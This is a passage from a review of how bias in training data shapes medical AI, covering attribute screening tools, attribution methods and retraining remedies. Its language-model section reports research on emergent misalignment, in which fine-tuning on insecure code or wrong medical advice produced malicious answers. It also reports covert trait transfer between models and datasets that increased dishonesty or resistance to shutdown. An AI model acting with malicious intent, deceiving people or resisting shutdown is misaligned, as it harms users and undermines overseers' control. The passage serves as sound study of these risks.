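They then took a fifth of the Stanford chest X-rays that showed fluid around the lungs and labelled them as showing none. This model had 11 million weights, and they calculated H only for its last layer. The wrong labels still tended to have higher influence, but many correct ones did too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. The researchers consider this better than chance, but it is weak evidence, because if a fifth of all the labels were wrong, ten random images would include at least three with wrong labels about a third of the time.

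The method would also be harder to use on real labelling bias, because it starts from test cases that the model got wrong and so needs correct test labels. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, the method will make the incorrect training labels look helpful.

Researchers have used faster approximations of H to trace the behaviour of large language models to their training text. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have found these estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove examples or change their weight. Relying on one type of attribution may also give an incomplete view, according to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), and someone acting in bad faith could pick the type that supports a desired claim. The best check is to retrain the model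 on changed data, which takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, this check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on one graphics processor.

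## Can screening a dataset predict which biases a model will learn?

Tracing a bias from a finished model back to its training data is slow and unreliable, so some researchers examine the data before anyone trains a model. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from a team at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow et al., 2023) presented a screening method for medical images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the G-AUDIT paper, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

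The method scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, on its utility (how much information it provides about the label) and its detectability (how easily a model can read it from the input). An attribute needs both to become a shortcut. A scanner's mark that is equally common on malignant and benign images doesn't help predict the label, and a model can't use the name of a clinic if nothing in the image reveals it.

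### Measuring utility

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain.

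In the earlier example of the scanner's mark, if there are equal numbers of malignant and benign images, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the mark appears on 80% of the malignant images and 20% of the benign ones, knowing whether an image has it leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so the utility is 0.278 bits. If it appears on 55% and 45%, 0.993 bits remain and the utility is 0.007 bits. The gap between the two percentages is one sixth as large, but the utility is about one thirty-eighth as large, because for small skews utility is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

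A sample of about 800 images gives an 80% chance of detecting even the weak skew in the data at the 5% significance level. The same mark's effect on the model's AUROC was too small to detect in most test sets, which is a good argument for screening.

The researchers publish the scores on a slightly different scale, where 1 means the attribute completely determines the label. They also correct for chance, because an attribute with many possible values will match the labels slightly by luck.

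### Measuring detectability

To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They typically divide the dataset into three parts, train on two and predict the third, then rotate the parts until every image has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. With Â for these predictions, the score in Data AUDIT is

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y),

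which is the information that the predictions share with the true attribute among images with the same label.

The comparison must stay within one label, because otherwise a network can seem to detect an artefact that doesn't exist. Suppose a developer has 500 malignant and 500 benign images and, without changing any of them, adds an "artefact" column to the records, with "yes" for 400 of the malignant images and 100 of the benign ones, and "no" for the rest. A network that recognises malignancy perfectly can answer "yes" for every malignant image and "no" for every benign one, and be right 80% of the time. But within either label it gives every image the same answer, so its predictions share no information with the column and the score is zero.

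Pavlak and colleagues ran this experiment on HAM10000, a public collection of skin images from two sites. Without changing the images, they labelled some as having an "invisible artefact" and varied how strongly that label was linked to malignancy. When the link was reasonably strong, networks predicted the artefact well above chance. The score that accounts for the malignancy label was never distinguishable from zero.

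To check that this correction doesn't hide real artefacts, they also added random noise to some images. Networks recognised the noise perfectly at strengths down to 0.05, and the score stayed at 0.997 or higher. At 0.01, the AUROC for recognising the noise fell to 0.71 and the score to 0.05, but a statistical test still detected it. (The test repeatedly swaps attribute values among similar cases and counts an attribute as detectable if its real score beats 95% of the scores after swapping.) At 0.001, the network did little better than guessing, and the test found nothing.

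Comparing only cases with the same label is right for images, because a disease changes the image. It can mislead when the input affects the label, as when a patient's condition on arrival affects whether they die. If 100 patients have only a wound, 100 have only an infection, 100 have both and 100 have neither, then wounds and infections are unrelated among the 400. But suppose that everyone with either condition dies and the rest survive. Among the 300 who died, half of the wounded patients had an infection, compared with all of those without a wound. Comparing only patients who died would show a link that doesn't exist among patients in general, so Drenkow and colleagues don't separate the data by label in such cases.

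Where they do separate it, G-AUDIT departs from the earlier method by training a different network for each label and then pooling the predictions, which may weaken the correction. For the invented column, a network trained only on malignant images could always predict "yes" and one trained only on benign images could always predict "no", and the pooled predictions would again be 80% correct. This false signal can't contain more information than the attribute's utility, so it is a minor problem when utility is low. It could be serious in data like the early COVID-19 collections, where an image's source almost determined its label.

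### Do the scores predict harm?

Pavlak and colleagues tested this by adding artefacts to the skin images, training models to detect malignancy, and measuring how much their AUROC fell on a worst-case test set, where every benign image had the artefact and no malignant image did. They first heavily compressed 1,000 of 7,387 images. As they strengthened the link between compression and malignancy in the training data, the AUROC on the worst-case images fell below 0.5, meaning that the models scored benign lesions as more likely to be malignant than actual malignant ones more often than not.

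They then tried 36 combinations of artefact and strength of association. The screen detected the artefact in 32 of them. The other four involved light compression, which had no measurable effect on the models (an average change in AUROC of 0.0003). Artefacts with higher utility tended to cause larger losses. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80. A correlation of 0.80 means that the more detectable of two such artefacts causes the larger loss about nine times in ten.

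The researchers calculated the scores without using the malignancy models, yet the scores correctly ranked the artefacts by the harm they later caused. The malignancy models also had a different and more powerful design than the networks that measured detectability, so the result doesn't depend on using the same network for both. However, all the artefacts were planted in a single collection of skin images, and the researchers knew exactly which images had them.

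### Findings in real datasets

Pavlak and colleagues screened the attributes that HAM10000 already contained and found that the source of the image was the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink marks. ICT&health describes how such a pattern can arise when a dataset combines images from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs to track how lesions grew.

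Drenkow and colleagues screened a larger collection, ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images. They left out images missing any attribute and scored the rest for the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
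| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the networks could recover much of the original height and width. Size and year have no medical meaning here, but they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes with the highest combined scores.

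An attribute can score high without being a shortcut. Older people have more skin cancer, so signs of age may be valid evidence for a model to use. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location on the body out of their ranking because all three are clinically relevant. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether each attribute near the top of a ranking is clinically relevant.

For text, Drenkow and colleagues used 5,201 short passages from medical records, in which annotators had marked whether a word such as "claims" or "refused" cast doubt on the patient. The passages were divided into three tasks, covering language about credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. In the compliance and appearance tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. This fits an earlier study, in which models trained on the same records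 probably did not encode race or sex beyond what the specialty could explain. In the credibility task, sex was unusually detectable, and this was the only task in which the earlier study could recover sex from the models' features. The agreement is encouraging, but it was not a prediction, because the researchers already knew the earlier results.

The researchers also screened the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients for a model that predicts death. Many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A model could learn from such a flag how a hospital orders its tests. Others included ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, which often indicate severe illness and may be good predictors. Across six types of prediction model, detectability correlated at 0.75 to 0.92 with how well the researchers could recover the same attributes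 from a trained mortality model. This correlation supports the measure of detectability but doesn't show that the mortality model used those attributes.

It is also unclear whether the malignancy model uses the year or image height when it classifies skin images. Its features encoded both almost perfectly, but the earlier examples showed that a model can encode an attribute without using it. Neither paper tests whether changing the year or the camera in real images changes the diagnosis.

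### How much could a model lose?

A utility of 0.05 is hard for a hospital to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues translate it into a possible loss of AUROC. They insert an artificial mark that a model can always detect, such as a watermark or an extra word. The mark matches the label in every case at first, and they then reverse it in a randomly chosen share of cases to lower its utility. They train a model at each level and compare its AUROC on test cases with the same pattern with its AUROC on cases where the mark always points to the wrong label. A developer can look up a real attribute's utility on the resulting curve to find the possible loss.

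The estimated loss was about 0.2 for the top attributes in the skin images and as high as 0.2 for some intensive-care attributes. These figures are approximate upper limits, because a real attribute is usually harder to detect than a watermark, and few hospitals would have a camera that always indicated the wrong diagnosis.

The earlier scanner example shows how far a ceiling can be from the likely result. As before, the table is for a model that would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the medical evidence alone and that gives the mark exactly the weight the training data justify. A mark on 63% and 37% of images has about the same utility as the top attributes in ISIC 2019, but the comparison is loose because the published scores are adjusted.

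| Mark on malignant and benign images | Utility in bits | AUROC in the training hospital | AUROC where the mark means nothing | AUROC where the mark is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.278 | 0.945 | 0.843 | 0.579 |
| 63% and 37% | 0.049 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 0.807 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.007 | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.870 |

In the middle row, AUROC falls by 0.10 in the worst case, but by only 0.02 when the model moves to a hospital where the mark carries no information. The largest possible drop also depends on the difficulty of the task. If the medical evidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, the same mark could lower it by 0.24, because the model would have weaker evidence to offset the mark. The published estimate of 0.2 lies between the two worst-case drops.

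The ceiling applies to one attribute at a time. With the medical evidence at 0.90, two unrelated marks like the one in the middle row could together lower performance by about 0.24 if both were always wrong.

### What a screen can miss

Developers can screen only the attributes they have recorded, and that list is never complete. A team at Dartmouth Health studied models that appeared to tell from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer. The models relied on clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Attempts to remove these clues had little success because the models learned other hidden patterns instead. Clustering methods can suggest attributes to add, but someone would still have to label them before screening.

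Scoring attributes separately can also miss a combination that predicts the diagnosis. Suppose two clinics each contribute 100 images from camera A and 100 from camera B. Malignant lesions appear in 80% of the images from camera A in the first clinic and camera B in the second, and in 20% of the other images. Half the images from each clinic and half from each camera show malignant lesions, so both attributes have a utility of zero. Together they carry 0.278 bits of information about the diagnosis, as much as the strong scanner mark. A developer could score combinations too, but 20 attributes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

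Screening results are also harder to interpret when attributes are correlated. In the hospital notes, specialty had a higher utility than race or sex, but all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could therefore treat women or Black patients differently. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking doesn't rule this out.

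An attribute can have a utility of zero even when the dataset has a serious shortage of examples from one group. For example, if a dataset has 950 patients with light skin and 50 with dark skin, and a fifth of each group has a malignant lesion, skin colour does not help predict the label. But the model has 190 malignant examples on light skin and only ten on dark skin, so it may never learn what the disease looks like on dark skin. The score of 0.000 for skin colour in ISIC 2019 therefore does not show that a model will work equally well on all skin. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool from Mount Sinai that is better suited to this problem because it screens a dataset by how learnable the task is in each subgroup.

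Utility is also measured against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. When missed diagnoses make one group's recorded disease rate match that of a fully diagnosed group, as in the earlier example, group membership has a utility of zero, even though some of the first group's labels are wrong. A screen of the care-management data, which *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* calls a classic case of proxy bias, would have had the same problem. With cost as the label, the screen would have measured how well race predicted spending but could not have shown that spending was a poor measure of need.

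Even a correct ranking is not enough to predict what a particular model will do. Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher on G-AUDIT, says in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* that "we have zero control over what the model uses". Models trained on the same data with different random seeds can rely on different features. Small scores can matter too. The weaker scanner mark would rank near the bottom of the ISIC table, but it changed some decisions at another hospital.

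Developers therefore still have to examine the model after training. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes the same team's earlier work on models that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The team compared maps of the image regions that mattered for the diagnosis with maps of those that mattered for predicting sex or race, and concluded that the models used demographic shortcuts that people could not see. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found several apparent shortcut patterns in models trained on ISIC 2019 and on chest X-rays. Checking images from the riskiest groups uncovered more of the models' errors than checking at random. But when the researchers covered the suspicious regions, performance often barely changed and sometimes improved.

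## Can developers predict how a language model will change before they train it?

Screens such as G-AUDIT score each recorded attribute against a single label, but the training data for a language model have no such label. They also have no column for the open-ended behaviours a hospital may want to predict, such as whether the model will understate some patients' pain, flatter its users or invent drug doses.

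Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on another. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned outdated names for birds and then answered questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Someone checking the bird names for mistakes would have had no reason to test for that change. The paper also cites data that was meant to teach business skills but made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered only after the model's release.

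### Bad medical advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour, especially harmful behaviour, that goes against the developers' intentions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on bad medical advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked them 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.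 Only the copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned.

The team repeated this with seven other subjects, including law and car repair. On average, training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to spot subtle errors. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and an absurd answer was scored as incoherent rather than misaligned. Ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so the health model's score could partly reflect the kind of advice it had learned to give.

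The researchers then mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong, compared with three quarters for programming answers. At 5% wrong answers, the health model still scored zero for misalignment, but an internal feature that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters had already become more active. This increase could serve as an early warning, but developers would have to fine-tune the model before they could detect it.

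That feature also suggests why narrow data have such broad effects. A model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Training on bad health advice may strengthen a malicious or sarcastic character, because this makes the advice more probable, and the character's other habits then become more likely too. This explanation is plausible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute the cause.

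Other experiments with bad medical advice disagree about how easily the effect occurs. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned, even one whose pretraining data contained extra text about well-behaved AI. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two models with 8 and 9 billion weights showed almost no misalignment, which the researchers attribute to the ordinary conversations that made up half of the training data. (With risky financial advice in the same mixture, one of the two still gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.)

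The evidence on model size conflicts as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. But Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found a 40% rate of emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

In a carefully curated medical dataset, far fewer than one in four answers should be wrong, so this failure seems unlikely. The harder problem is that a developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions would normally test it on medical questions, so they might not notice a change in its answers on other topics.

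### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer who knew enough medicine could at least find the wrong answers in those datasets. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data with no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises it. The researchers told GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

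The teacher's code and written reasoning had the same effect. Numbers from a misaligned teacher led the student to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. In the *Nature* study, the effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) later found the effect in models that take images as well as text.

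Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why a shared starting model would matter. Suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any training text, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Jd, where J describes how strongly each weight affects the output. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

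s = η JᵀJd,

where η (eta) is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

s · d = η |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the step can't push the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, and it usually pushes the student in a similar one.

A hypothetical model with two weights, both starting at 0, illustrates this. Its output on number tasks is the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls is the first weight. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises the first weight to 1, so its output on number tasks also becomes 1. A student that starts as the same model and learns to match this output raises both weights to 0.5, so it acquires half the teacher's preference for owls from numbers alone. But if the student were a different model, whose preference for owls was the first weight minus the second, the same training would leave that preference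 at 0.

The argument covers only one small training step and doesn't establish a minimum size for the effect. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but the GPT-4.1 teacher's preference for owls came from an instruction.

### Does the student need the same starting model?

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. Student models were trained on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain when it did.

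| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these rates are well above chance, so a shared starting model is not necessary. But without one, the typical gain falls from 35 points to less than three.

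The training method also matters. Developers often fine-tune a model through a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest adapter. This may seem surprising, since an adapter restricts how much a model can change. Adding more distinct examples also strengthened the effect. But a suitable method doesn't guarantee the effect, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that it doesn't occur reliably for all biases and models.

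Researchers disagree about which features of the data carry the trait from teacher to student. Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) added random noise to the weights of a starting model before making both teacher and student from it. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If transfer depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Hadley and Gultepe therefore think that accidental links inside the model play a key role.

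Tang and colleagues found that 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia when they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. In OLMo only 5% to 36% remained, and earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes nearly eliminated the effect. A developer could compare a teacher's number frequencies with those of an unbiased model, but in many models this check would miss most of the signal.

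### Medical models trained on synthetic text

No published study appears to have tested subliminal learning on clinical data, although developers already train medical models on text written by other models. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) gave hospital discharge summaries to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which wrote more than 630,000 questions and answers about them. They then fine-tuned smaller Llama models on this material to extract facts from notes. On 1,000 similar questions with answers that people had checked, the student model with 8 billion weights was right 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the 70-billion-weight teacher. This test of accuracy can't show whether the student also picked up the teacher's habits in describing or judging patients.

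Some features of that project would favour subliminal transfer. Woo and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on a very large number of distinct examples, and both choices strengthened transfer in the experiments with cats. But the teacher and students were models of different sizes, and the typical gain between sizes of Pythia was only about two points.

Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrase existing texts, then strictly filtered the results for faithfulness. Training on these paraphrases increased student models' preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the effect persisted even when the text contradicted the preference. A model that rewrites patient notes, for example to remove identifying details, does a similar task. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026),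 in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that filtered synthetic text could also pass on stereotypes about race, religion, class and gender.

Filtered prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another, which the shared-start argument doesn't explain. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference by reading such data, so this transfer may be less hidden than transfer through numbers. A biased teacher can also pass on its bias openly, in the medical answers it writes, and that is probably the more common risk.

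### Forecasting a named trait

Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025, a method that Ye and colleagues list among the ways to screen data before training. The developer first names a trait, such as flattery. The model answers a set of questions under instructions to flatter and again under instructions not to, and the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases gives a direction v. The developer then calculates

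shift = average of a · v over the training answers − average of a · v over the model's own answers,

where a is the model's activity on an answer to one of the questions in the dataset. A large positive shift warns that training will make the model flatter people more. The subtraction is necessary because some questions invite flattery from any model.

The method depends on the direction keeping its meaning while the model trains. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished model, which supports this assumption. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), traits that were easier to steer also passed more strongly from teacher to student through unrelated numbers, with a correlation of 0.75. But Tang and colleagues could no longer detect a similar link in their small models once they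 accounted for how strongly the teacher showed the trait.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a second method in *From Data to Behavior*. They averaged a model's activity over the training examples, then added this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each subject after the researchers had removed references to it from the data.

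| Subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but is far too low, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The two close predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing the outcome.

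Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Alignment Forecasting*, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception and flattery. For each combination, they tried to forecast whether fine-tuning would clearly increase the failure, as measured by 200 multiple-choice questions. In their best method, a language model inspects the dataset and writes a report on its faults. Another step uses this report to score how coherently the data push towards the named failure and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour in general. A statistical formula combines the two scores with the failure's frequency in earlier training runs and the tested model's failure rate before fine-tuning.

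On models and datasets that the formula had not seen, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.80. When leading language models read 100 examples and estimated the probability directly, they scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The best method's balanced accuracy was 69.7%, and the failure occurred in about 22% of the test cases. If the method is equally accurate for both outcomes, 1,000 such forecasts would include about 153 correct warnings, 236 false alarms and 67 missed failures. These forecasts could help a developer decide which datasets to examine first, but they aren't accurate enough to be the basis for approving a dataset.

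Chen and colleagues also removed training examples that the forecasts helped flag. This often reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but in open conversations the improvement was within the margin of error.

### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

All three methods need someone to name the trait or write test questions about it. Ye and colleagues tested how well people and language models predict changes with less guidance. They assembled 6,575 small datasets that each changed at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training data. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose a behaviour from the list for each one. In 63% of trials, they chose a behaviour that the dataset did change. Guessing would have given 50%, because many datasets changed several behaviours.

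A leading language model scored 86%, but always predicting more resistance to shutdown would have scored about 67%, because that share of the datasets in this study had that effect. On a stricter measure, which counts only the behaviour that Ye and colleagues had targeted, the language model scored 57%, the researchers 21% and guessing 12.5%.

Without a list, a language model made four guesses about each dataset, and at least one matched the targeted behaviour for 81% of the datasets, so open-ended guessing seems to work fairly often. But every dataset had a side effect, so the result doesn't show how often the model would flag harmless data.

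In 72% of cases, a dataset had the same side effect on all five other models the team tried, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the data and is in principle predictable. The figure was only 53% for the datasets that all three automated auditors had misjudged, and some effects disappeared when the team fine-tuned the same model again. A forecast based on the data alone could not reliably get those cases right.

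Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, searched for unnamed biases in filtered text. Their program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts the average for unbiased models' answers to the same question, and looks up the 20 closest terms in a large vocabulary. When the comparison answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, those terms included one related to the bias for 97% of the datasets and one related to any given wrong topic for 7%. When the teacher was unknown, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method finds a general topic, such as religion for a bias towards Catholicism, but can't show whether the bias is for or against it. Every example in these datasets came from a biased teacher, which makes the signal stronger than it would be in mixed data.

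Clinical bias would be harder to find this way because it usually links a group of patients to a decision. Medical notes mention both Asian patients and drug doses for good reasons, so neither topic would stand out. A developer could instead forecast each possible link, but 20 patient attributes and 30 decisions make 600 links. A forecaster as accurate as Chen and colleagues' best one would raise about 180 false alarms on data that caused none of these biases. None of the forecasting studies tried to predict a disparity between groups of patients.

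A forecast may save little effort when developers already know which trait to test for. For the panda data, the method of Wang and colleagues took about 7 minutes on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning took 42 minutes. A developer with a small dataset could instead fine-tune a trial copy of the model and run a counterfactual test on it. Forecasts would be more useful when training is long and expensive, or if they could warn of a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Chen and colleagues' score for general misbehaviour comes closest to such a warning, because it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that appeared after fine-tuning. They propose testing it on failure modes left out of the forecaster's training, but have not yet done so.

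## Does retraining remove the bias?

A developer who finds a bias will usually try to remove it by training the model again, on different data or with a different method. The argument that distortions outlast retraining rests on four claims:

1. The new training data share the flaw of the old data.
2. The model keeps the features it learned from the biased data.
3. A remedy that helps one group harms another.
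4. A gap that closes at one hospital reopens at another.

Each claim holds for some models, but in other cases retraining has removed most of a bias.

### How developers retrain a model

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is the model's average error over all training cases, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Rebalancing gives every group the same weight, for example by showing the model cases from small groups more often. Worst-group training concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. With θ for the model's weights and L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g, it looks for

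min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ].

In practice, the training program keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest loss. The table shows three invented models for 900 patients from one group and 100 from another.

| Model | Loss, large group | Loss, small group | Average over patients | Average over groups | Highest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
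| B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Of these three, A scores best on the objective used in ordinary training, B on the one used in rebalancing, and C on the one used in worst-group training. C's loss is 0.01 lower than B's on the small group and 0.11 higher on the large group.

Other remedies work on the inside of the network. To remove group information, developers often train a second network to guess the patient's group from the model's features, and train the model to make those guesses fail. In last-layer retraining, they retrain only the final prediction layer, usually on balanced data, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. This method assumes that a biased model has also learned good medical features but weighs them badly. Developers can also fine-tune the whole model on a smaller set of corrected or balanced cases.

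### New data with the old flaw

None of these methods corrects a wrong label. If doctors missed a quarter of the cases in one group, doubling that group's weight doubles the weight of its correct and incorrect labels alike, and a quarter of its cases are still labelled healthy. Worst-group training could make the bias worse, because labels that contradict the images tend to raise a group's loss, and the method would then give those labels more weight.

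Rebalancing can also leave a shortcut in place if the developer balances the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* sets up such a case with chest X-rays in which half the patients of each sex have fluid around the lungs. The presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. On such images, a model that relied on pacemakers would be right more often for the first sex, so a tester would see a gap between men and women.

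The data are already balanced by sex and diagnosis, so balancing them that way would not remove the bias. With equal numbers of men and women, the pacemaker would still match the diagnosis in 87.5% of images. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis lowers this to 50% overall, but the match would be 73% in one sex and 36% in the other, so a model that can recognise sex could still use the pacemaker. Only balancing all three attributes together removes the link completely. In the study's experiments, some choices of groups to balance left models worse than ordinary training did.

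### Features that outlast fine-tuning

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether the effects of early training persist after later training. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, they trained an image generator to produce chest CT scans for any combination of sex, age band and COVID-19 status. They pretrained some classifiers on 40,000 synthetic images spread evenly over the 20 combinations, and others on 58,499 synthetic images that matched the uneven mix of the real training data. They then fine-tuned each classifier on between 1% and 100% of the real images.

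The table shows results on real scans for ten groups defined by age and sex. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing.

| Training | Average score | Score in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Balanced synthetic images, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |
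| Balanced synthetic images mixed with 500 real ones | 0.70 | 0.16 |

Classifiers pretrained on the uneven synthetic images scored about 0.12 lower on average than those pretrained on balanced ones, regardless of how many real images were used for fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning on all the real images, they still scored below the classifier trained only on real images. However, most of the 0.12 gap seems to come from the benefit of balanced pretraining. With all the real images, the classifiers pretrained on balanced images scored about 0.89, which puts those pretrained on uneven images at about 0.77, close to the 0.78 for real images alone.

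The result comes from one dataset and one generator. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned at a tenth of the original learning rate, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. The claim that 585 real images were enough needs qualifying, because the generator had been trained on 62,829 other real images. Some of those also appear to be in the test data. That overlap could inflate the scores for both kinds of pretraining, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

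In a second study, *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with biased models that they had trained to recognise melanoma in skin images and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They fine-tuned these models for a tenth of the original training time on unused images from the same sources, balanced by skin tone, sex or age. They then tested the fine-tuned models on six datasets from other sources.

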